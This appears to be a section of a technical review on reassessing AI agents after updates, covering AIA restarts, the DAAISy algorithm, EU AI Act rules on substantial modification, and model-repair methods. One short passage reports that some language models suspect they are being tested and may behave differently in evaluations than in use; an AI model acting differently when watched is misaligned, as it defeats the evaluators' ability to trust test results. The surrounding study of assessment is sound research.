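In the paper that introduced AIA, Verma and colleagues say that AIA can restart its questioning if learning or a software update changes the agent. They say that methods that rely on observed plans would need an arbitrarily long time to collect enough new data.

The argument that restarting is quick is strong, at least for benchmark agents. At 370 queries of about 5 milliseconds each, restarting AIA on the rover would take two seconds. With a realistic robot simulator that needed a minute per query, it would take more than six hours, which is still practical after an occasional update. Most of that time would be spent confirming things the assessor already knew, though, which is the reason for trying to repair the old model instead. The contrast with learning from observation is also overstated, because SAM, which needed little data on the benchmarks,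 can restart too, by discarding the old log. After the store change it would correctly keep "not store_full" as a precondition, although it couldn't show that the precondition was real.

A restart can reveal only changes present in the simulator. If the real rover's drill wears out and the simulated one doesn't, AIA will return the old model again, and the user will trust it more than before.

Deciding when to restart is harder. An announced release is an obvious time to do it, but Zara's jump in May came without one. The user could compare the model's predictions with the agent's everyday work. This would catch the battery change at the first success, but the store change only at the first failure, when the user has already relied on the wrong model. Occasionally repeating some of the old queries takes fewer queries than a full restart but easily misses a small change. Suppose there is one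 query for each of the rover's 402 pal-tuples (by Nayyar and colleagues' count) and only one query would now get a different answer. Repeating 20 queries at random would have a 5 per cent chance of including it.

The alternative is a fixed schedule. Zhang and Esposito derive an approximate formula for the best interval between evaluations:

h* = √(2c / (κq))

Here c is the cost of one evaluation, κ is the loss from acting on an inaccurate estimate, and q is the rate of drift, measured as the variance that builds up per week. An agent that drifts four times as fast needs evaluating twice as often. They didn't know c or κ for Zara, so they calculated how long an evaluation stays informative. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about Zara's score is as large as the biggest change they saw around any release. The 95 per cent interval runs from one week to 21, because 14 batches of recordings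 are too few to estimate a rate of drift precisely, and most of the unexplained movement came in a single jump. Symbolic models have no comparable estimate in pal-tuples per week, so assessors mostly have to guess how often to evaluate.

Restarting doesn't help if the agent changes again during the new assessment. This will rarely happen if the agent is updated every few weeks and an assessment takes hours. But an agent that learns from experience may learn from the queries themselves. If the assessor wipes its memory before each query, the answers describe an agent that lacks the deployed agent's experience. A better solution is to question a frozen copy of the agent, including its memory, so that every answer comes from the same version. Biswas and colleagues propose storing such snapshots regularly, for other reasons. The maker has to cooperate, and if the agent uses a language model that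 another company hosts and updates, the maker may be unable to freeze it.

A frozen copy may also behave differently in a test than in use. Some language models write during evaluations that they suspect they are being tested. The suspicion may not change what a model does, but if it does, it is a hidden condition of every query, and restarting the agent repeatedly won't show how it acts without it.

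### Changes after assessment in EU law

The European Union's AI Act also relies on a form of restart. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". CERRE explains that this is a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. It exempts changes in systems that go on learning if the provider determined those changes in advance and had them assessed.

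These rules don't apply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to CERRE, the postponement still needed formal adoption in June 2026.

The Act's test works best when a change is a distinct event. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents under EU Law*, argue that the idea behind it comes from product rules written with software patches in mind. An agent that accumulates memories or connects to newly found tools can move outside its assessed behaviour without any event triggering a new assessment. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift can't be traced does not currently meet the Act's requirements. No court has tested this legal opinion, but it would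 make the provider responsible for noticing changes.

Regulators then need a way to measure how much a system has changed. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests comparing capabilities or individual answers before and after a modification, or using indirect measures of how extensive the modification was. For an agent with a symbolic model, the assessor could list the pal-tuples that differ. But the number of differences wouldn't be enough to determine whether a change was substantial. A difference of one pal-tuple could be the rover's refusal to overfill its store or the loss of a precondition that keeps a robot arm still while someone is within reach.

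## Updating an old model instead of starting again

To avoid relearning the whole model, Nayyar and colleagues designed DAAISy (Differential Assessment of AI Systems), an algorithm that keeps the old model and queries the agent only about the parts that may have changed.

DAAISy's inputs are the changed agent in a simulator, the old model, a few traces of the agent's behaviour since the change, and a set of random states. It works in four steps:

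1. It flags every pal-tuple whose old mode the new traces contradict.
2. It compares the agent's plans with the shortest plans in the old model, and flags actions that seem to have stopped working.
3. It marks all flagged pal-tuples as undecided and keeps the old mode for the rest.
4. It settles the undecided ones by querying the agent, much as AIA does.

### Flagging what may have changed

For the first step, DAAISy uses the elimination table for complete recordings. It flags a pair of a predicate and an action if the new transitions rule out the pair's old value. In the rover's battery change, if we again assume that the battery can be at only one level at a time, a single successful sample contradicts the old values for battery_half, battery_full and battery_reserve. DAAISy flags both pal-tuples of each pair, six in all, and five of these have really changed. It also settles some modes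 from the trace, without a query.

This step misses the store change, because successful runs never contradict a model that lacks a precondition. Nayyar and colleagues say that an agent has lost functionality if getting from some state to another now takes more actions than before. To detect this, they put the agent into an "optimal planning mode", in which it always uses as few actions as possible. A planner then finds the shortest plan in the old model for every stretch of the new trace. A trace of ten transitions has 11 states and therefore 55 stretches. If a plan is shorter than the stretch it was compared with, something in that plan no longer works.

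Suppose the changed rover is equipped, at waypoint1, on half charge, and has a full store. Suppose also that it has an action, drop, that empties the store and does nothing else. Asked for a rock sample, it does this:

- Observed plan: drop, sample_rock (two actions)
- Shortest plan in the old model: sample_rock (one action)

Both plans end in the same state, with a sample taken, the store full and the battery on reserve. Each observed transition fits the old model, but the rover's plan is one action longer than the old plan. DAAISy compares the two plans step by step, finds that sample_rock is the first action in the old plan that the rover didn't take, and flags all of that action's pal-tuples. Counting only the seven predicates that the two versions of the rover mention, sample_rock has 14 pal-tuples, one of which has changed. The same method works for Srivastava and Verma's robot, which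 now drives from the lab to the warehouse via the factory, taking two actions instead of one.

When an agent departs from an old plan, the first action it replaces may still work, because the problem may be a later action. Nayyar and colleagues leave out this possibility when they justify flagging the first differing action by saying that it must either have become impossible or have lost some of its effects. Suppose a robot used to reach the warehouse by taking a lift to the basement and driving through a tunnel. It can no longer enter the tunnel, so it now drives along three corridors. DAAISy would flag the lift, which still works, and might never query the tunnel. An assessor can avoid this by giving the agent the whole old plan as a query, because the answer includes the number of steps the agent completed.

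### Settling the flagged pal-tuples

Like AIA, DAAISy makes three variants of the model for each undecided pal-tuple. If the action appears in the new trace, DAAISy already has a state in which the action works. It removes the predicate from that state and has the agent execute the action once. This avoids the search for a successful state, which was AIA's weak point. If the action doesn't appear in the trace, DAAISy uses AIA's planned queries.

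As published, the one-action query can fail to distinguish the variants "negative" and "absent". It removes the predicate from a state, which makes the predicate false under the closed-world assumption. In the rover's trace, sampling worked with store_full already false, so removing it changes nothing and sampling works again, as both variants predict. To separate them, the assessor has to make the store full. The implementation may well do this, since Nayyar and colleagues report that DAAISy always returned a single model, but anyone rebuilding the algorithm from the paper should give the predicate its opposite value instead of removing it.

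### Experiments

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six planning benchmarks. They used the standard version of each benchmark as the changed agent's true model, and made "old" models by altering its pal-tuples at random, deleting some entries and adding others. For each domain, DAAISy received a single trace of ten transitions from an optimal plan, and this trace stayed the same however much the old model differed from the true one.

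The table gives the average number of queries when half of all pal-tuples had changed. Nayyar and colleagues stopped counting AIA's queries once its model was as accurate as DAAISy's. The last column, from the original AIA experiments, gives the number of queries AIA needed to finish, assuming the versions of the domains are comparable.

| Domain | Pal-tuples | DAAISy | AIA, to equal accuracy | AIA, to finish |
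|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15 | 17 |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32 | 39 |
| Satellite | 50 | 9 | 34 | 41 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40 | 48 |
| Termes | 134 | 27 | 115 | 134 |
| Rovers | 402 | 61 | 316 | 370 |

AIA needed two to five times as many queries as DAAISy to reach the same accuracy. That accuracy was below 100 per cent, however, and AIA could go on to learn a complete model with relatively few extra queries. In Rovers, it would have needed 54 more. A user choosing between the methods there is therefore comparing 61 queries for a DAAISy model with errors and 370 for an AIA model without them.

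DAAISy's models were nearly correct in Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40 per cent of the pal-tuples had changed. Accuracy was at least 70 per cent in five of the six domains when more than half had changed, and at least 50 per cent in all six when every pal-tuple had changed. An old model with every pal-tuple wrong has an accuracy of zero, so DAAISy learned a lot from ten transitions and a few dozen queries. But 50 per cent is a low score, since a blank model of Blocksworld gets 48. In a model the size of the rover's, 70 per cent accuracy would leave about 120 pal-tuples wrong.

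Nearly all of these errors are changes that DAAISy didn't flag. Nayyar and colleagues say that DAAISy always finds the correct mode for a pal-tuple it has flagged, but an unflagged pal-tuple keeps its old mode because DAAISy never queries it. Ten transitions can't show much about a domain with nine actions, such as Rovers. If an action doesn't occur in the trace, DAAISy can flag it only when the old model has a shorter plan that uses it.

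The experiments are less informative about small updates, which are probably the most common kind. After the store change, the old model is still right about 401 of the rover's 402 pal-tuples, or 99.8 per cent. An algorithm that returned the old model unchanged would get that score, and one that found the change would get only 0.2 points more. A more useful test would alter one or two preconditions at a time and report how often DAAISy found them. Nayyar and colleagues' plots include low levels of drift, but they show average accuracy instead.

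### Consistent with the evidence, but wrong

The main theorem is that every model DAAISy returns is consistent with all the traces and all the agent's answers. Suppose the only trace shows the changed rover starting with an empty store and taking one sample. The old model fits every transition and has no shorter plan than the one in the trace, so DAAISy flags no changes, asks the agent no questions and returns the old model unchanged. This result satisfies the theorem, but the mission planner still wrongly believes that the rover can take a sample when its store is full.

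The paper's definition of consistency with a trace is weaker still. It requires that an action's preconditions held before it ran and that its listed effects held afterwards, but not that everything else stayed the same. A model with no preconditions and no effects is therefore consistent with every successful run. DAAISy wouldn't return such a model, because its elimination table is stricter than the definition. But the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the list of side effects is complete.

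Nayyar and colleagues also point out that some finite set of observations would lead DAAISy to flag every change, which would make its model completely correct. The assessor cannot tell whether the available traces form such a set.

The need for an optimal planning mode limits which agents DAAISy suits. In the experiments, the agent was a conventional planner with settings that guarantee shortest plans. An agent that follows a learned policy or runs on a language model generally has no such setting. DAAISy can still assess such agents, but less efficiently. If an agent takes a pointless detour, DAAISy flags actions that haven't changed, which wastes queries but doesn't put errors into the model. With a very erratic agent, it would flag almost everything and need about as many queries as starting again.

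DAAISy also works only if the vocabulary stays the same. If the rover's new drill overheats and the user has no predicate for a hot drill, no mode of any pal-tuple can describe the change. Nayyar and colleagues leave this case for future work.

New actions are supposed to be easier. Nayyar and colleagues suggest adding each one to the old model with no preconditions and no effects. But DAAISy queries a pal-tuple only if something contradicts it. If the new action doesn't occur in the trace and doesn't seem to offer a shortcut, the final model will describe it as always possible and having no effect. That would badly mislead a user who doesn't know the command, so the assessor should flag every pal-tuple of a new action from the start.

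Finally, the agent must not change again before DAAISy finishes assessing it. DAAISy combines the trace and the query answers by elimination, so a second update during the assessment would cause the same problem as mixing old and new logs.

### Choosing between repairs

Once a query has contradicted the old model, the next problem is deciding what to change. Researchers in knowledge representation studied this problem before DAAISy, for cases where the new information is simply given. *Updating Action Domain Descriptions* (Eiter, Erdem and colleagues, 2005) describes an agent that knows that a television's power button switches the power on and off, and that the television is on exactly when the power is on. The agent then learns that the button on the remote control turns the television off while the power stays on. If it just adds this to what it knows, pressing the remote button becomes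 impossible whenever the television is on, because the television would then be off with the power on, which the old rule forbids. The agent also knows that pressing the button is always possible, so it has to give something up.

Eiter and colleagues divide the old description into laws that may change and laws that may not. An acceptable update contains all the new laws and all the fixed ones, and satisfies any stated conditions. It also drops as few of the changeable laws as possible, in the sense that no set of dropped laws could be put back without breaking a condition. In the example, it is enough to drop the law that the television is on whenever the power is on.

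Dropping a whole law can be too drastic. Suppose the old law is that sampling a rock produces a sample, and the new information is that sampling with a full store produces nothing. Eiter and colleagues suggest splitting the old law into a separate law for each case, here a full store and a store with room, so that the agent drops only the law for a full store.

They also distinguish learning more about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. In an unchanged world, the updated description should still account for every earlier observation. After a change, the agent may drop conditions that came from old observations. The learners in the previous section could not do this, because they treated every observation as permanent.

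Finding a minimal update is hard in general. Deciding whether an acceptable one exists is NP-complete even without extra conditions, and the problem is two levels higher in the polynomial hierarchy with conditions about the results of actions. The task is easier if the description splits into parts that share no predicates or actions, because the agent can then update each part separately.

A small repair isn't necessarily the correct one. Newer tools for correcting planning models also look for minimal changes, and the repairs they can find depend on the evidence available. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) starts from a plan that is known to work. Its repairs remove a condition or an effect, or add an effect, but never add a precondition, since a working plan gives no evidence that one is missing. *Told You That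 Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) uses both working plans and plans that the old model allows but that fail in reality, such as a failed query to a changed agent.

Even when a plan fails, several repairs of the same size can often explain the failure. Suppose the rover can't sample with a full store and half a charge. One added precondition would explain this, but it could be either room in the store or a full battery. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), language models propose such single edits, in one version using only the names of the actions and predicates. This may work well when a human author has forgotten something obvious, but it seems a poor way to assess a changed agent, because names indicate what an action was meant to do, and an update can make the agent do something else.

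Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, keep every repair that fits the observations and use them all to make decisions. They simulated 24 devices, each with two stages that accept or reject a combination of four switches according to a hidden rule. After six observations of each rule, a language model (GPT-6 Astra) proposed one repair that fitted. In one recorded case, 20 repairs were still possible for the first stage and nine for the second. A controller that relied on the proposed repair gave up and used a backup, at a cost of 8 units. A controller that gave the proposal half the weight and spread the rest over all the possible repairs ran one test, at a cost of 1 unit, and then found a route that cost 3.25 units.

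The average gains were small. Spreading the weight in this way lowered costs by about 2 per cent compared with trusting the proposed repair, even without any tests. If resetting the device before each test added to the cost, testing might not be worthwhile for a single task. The controller did better overall when it gave all possible repairs equal weight and learned only from its ordinary work than when it used the half-weighted proposal and carefully chosen tests. In the recorded case, too, equal weights led straight to the 3.25 route without a test. A repair proposed by a strong language model was therefore less useful here than one might expect, although the devices were artificial and very small.

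Hwang and Won's rule for when to stop testing applies more widely. A test has no value for a decision if the same choice would be best whatever the result. For example, if nobody plans to put a second sample in a full store, the mission planner doesn't need to know whether the rover would do so. An assessor who writes a model for many users can't rely on this, because another user may have a different plan.

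### When changes keep coming

DAAISy handles one change at a time, and someone has to signal that a change may have happened. An earlier system, Marshal, assumes that the model could change at any moment. *Maintaining Evolving Domain Models* (Bryce, Benton and Boldt, 2016) illustrates Marshal with an example from the International Space Station. One task uses nitrogen from a tank, and another closes the tank's valves to check for leaks. The flight controllers know that the two tasks can't overlap, but the planners' software doesn't include that rule. For a while the schedules happen to keep the tasks apart, but eventually one schedule overlaps them and the plan fails.

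Marshal tries to keep the software's model in line with what the human expert currently believes. It uses a particle filter, a method for tracking something hidden and changing by means of many weighted guesses. Each "particle" is a complete candidate model. After each plan or answer from the expert, Marshal does the following:

1. It makes small random changes to the particles, to allow for the possibility that the expert's model has changed.
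2. It gives more weight to particles that agree with the new evidence. The likelihood is 0.99 for agreement and 0.01 for disagreement.
3. It draws a new set of particles according to their weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones mostly disappear.

One contradictory observation therefore makes a candidate unlikely but doesn't eliminate it for good, and changes can bring back a precondition that an earlier observation ruled out.

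Bryce and colleagues tested Marshal on four planning domains with a simulated expert, whose model changed six times. After each change, the expert supplied 108 valid plans and answered between zero and three questions per plan. Marshal then estimated whether each of 28 test plans was valid. In every case, more questions either reduced the error or left it unchanged, and they tended to help more when Marshal had more particles. The best version changed its particles in plausible ways, for example by assuming that actions often delete their own preconditions, and applied each change to all objects of the same kind.

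The versions that assumed change generally had lower errors than one that assumed none. But that version also learned only from the expert's answers and direct edits, not from the plans, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from assuming change. The questions would also be a lot of work for the expert, who would answer 1,944 of them over the six changes at three per plan.

Marshal's questions have the form "is this a precondition of that action?". Nayyar and colleagues point out that a black-box agent usually can't answer such questions about itself. An assessor could replace each question with an experiment in the simulator and keep the rest of the method. The adapted method would suit an agent that changes often and without notice.

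Other systems update a model because the surroundings change, even though the agent is the same. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, a framework for agents that detect such changes and adapt their own planning models. *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this when actions have uncertain outcomes. Its examples are a warehouse robot that finds a corridor blocked by a spill and one whose gripper has become slippery.

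The CLaP algorithm (continual learning and planning) compares every transition with the robot's current model. If a transition doesn't fit, CLaP marks the predicates involved and designs experiments to relearn them, using the method behind QACE. It keeps checking transitions during the experiments, so it can also relearn anything that changes in the meantime. If the robot repeatedly fails to reach its goal, or no plan in the model reaches it, CLaP explores at random until it finds a transition that doesn't fit the model.

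A change in probabilities needs different treatment, because every outcome may still be possible under the old model. CLaP counts how often each outcome occurs and, after more than 100 uses of an action, applies a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts are from what the model predicts. If the difference is too large, CLaP estimates the probabilities again. In a small experiment with two levers, the better lever's success rate fell from 80 to 10 per cent while the other's rose from 20 to 90. CLaP switched levers and reached its goal about 1,550 times in 2,000 steps. A version of QACE that reacts only to impossible transitions kept pulling the old lever and reached the goal about 950 times. CLaP repeats the test after each further use of an action, so over a long period it will sometimes raise a false alarm by chance, but this only leads to a new estimate.

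In their main experiments, Karia and colleagues compare updating with starting again more directly than the DAAISy paper does. In four domains, they gave each system a series of five tasks, with 100,000 simulator steps per task. Before each new task, they altered the preconditions or effects of one randomly chosen action. CLaP repaired its model, while the modified QACE relearned everything whenever it noticed a discrepancy. CLaP completed far more tasks in three of the domains. In Elevators, one change made some actions possible only in remote states. QACE used up its steps trying to relearn those actions, though the task didn't require them, and did worse than a standard reinforcement learner with no model. Repairing the model brought little benefit in the fourth domain, Tireworld, which has two actions and four predicates.

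These results are good evidence that a working robot should repair its model. They apply less well to assessment, because CLaP saves effort by not learning about actions that its current task doesn't need. A user who wants to know what the robot might do on another task needs descriptions of those actions too. The theoretical guarantee, that enough new transitions will bring the model closer to the truth, also holds only while nothing changes. If the environment changes faster than CLaP can collect transitions, the model may never catch up. The experiments changed the environment only between tasks, so they provide little evidence about how CLaP copes with a change in the middle of learning.

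A local repair can also break something that used to work. Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, guard against this in agents that play Atari-style games using a readable symbolic model. A language model proposes small edits to the symbolic model, and the system compares the edited model with the old one on four measures, including the game score and how well the model predicts the results of chosen actions. By default, an edit must improve at least one measure without making any other much worse. An assessor could apply the same rule to an agent's model by saving earlier queries, repeating them on the changed agent, and checking each proposed repair against all the new answers.

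### Update or restart

For an agent like the rover, updating instead of restarting would save less than two seconds in a fast simulator, which is too little to justify a less reliable model. If each query took a minute, updating would save about five hours, which starts to matter if the agent changes every day. For a small model like Gripper's, updating saves only about ten queries, so it is hardly ever worth the risk.

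The decision depends on what a missed change would cost. Let c be the cost of one query, p the probability that the update leaves a harmful error in the model, and L the loss if it does. Assuming that AIA's own conditions hold, so that a restart leaves no such error, restarting the rover's assessment is worthwhile if

p · L > (370 − 61) · c = 309c

Suppose a query takes a minute and an hour of simulator time costs $2. The extra 309 queries then cost about $10. Even if p is only 1 per cent, restarting is worthwhile whenever a missed change would cost more than about $1,000, and a failed rover mission costs far more than that. Updating is the better choice only when queries are slow or expensive, for example because each one needs a physical robot or a person to reset the scene.

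The assessor doesn't know p in advance, since finding the amount of change is the purpose of the assessment. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much change should prompt a restart, and Karia and colleagues leave the choice between repairing and relearning to future work. The share of pal-tuples that the first new trace contradicts gives a rough indication of p. If ten transitions contradict a large part of what the old model predicts about them, the rest of the model is probably unreliable too, and the assessor should start again.

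The old model can also reduce the number of queries even if the learner doesn't assume it is correct. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) describes this approach for automata, the state machines that Angluin's L* learns. The AL# algorithm uses models of earlier systems to choose queries, but checks its final model with a teacher who knows the true system. It therefore learns the correct automaton even if the earlier models were wrong. Without such a teacher, the final model is guaranteed to be correct only on the sequences that the algorithm has tested.

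For a symbolic model, the assessor could use the old model to find, for each action, a state in which it should work. It would run the action there, then test the preconditions by reversing one predicate at a time. Whenever the action still succeeds, comparing the two runs also shows its effect on that predicate. The rover has nine actions and 201 predicate-action pairs, so this takes about 210 runs, more than three times as many as DAAISy used but little more than half of AIA's 370. The method would catch the store change even if the trace contained no sign of it. If an action no longer works in its old state, as after the battery change, the assessor has found a change but needs more runs to find a new working state. The method also needs conjunctive preconditions and a simulator that accepts the altered states, so it can't test predicates separately if they always change together.

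An assessor who can't do all 210 runs should begin with the preconditions that keep the agent from doing damage. If, in the old model, a robot arm moves only when nobody is within reach, the assessor can test this with one query by placing a simulated person within reach and seeing whether the arm stays still.
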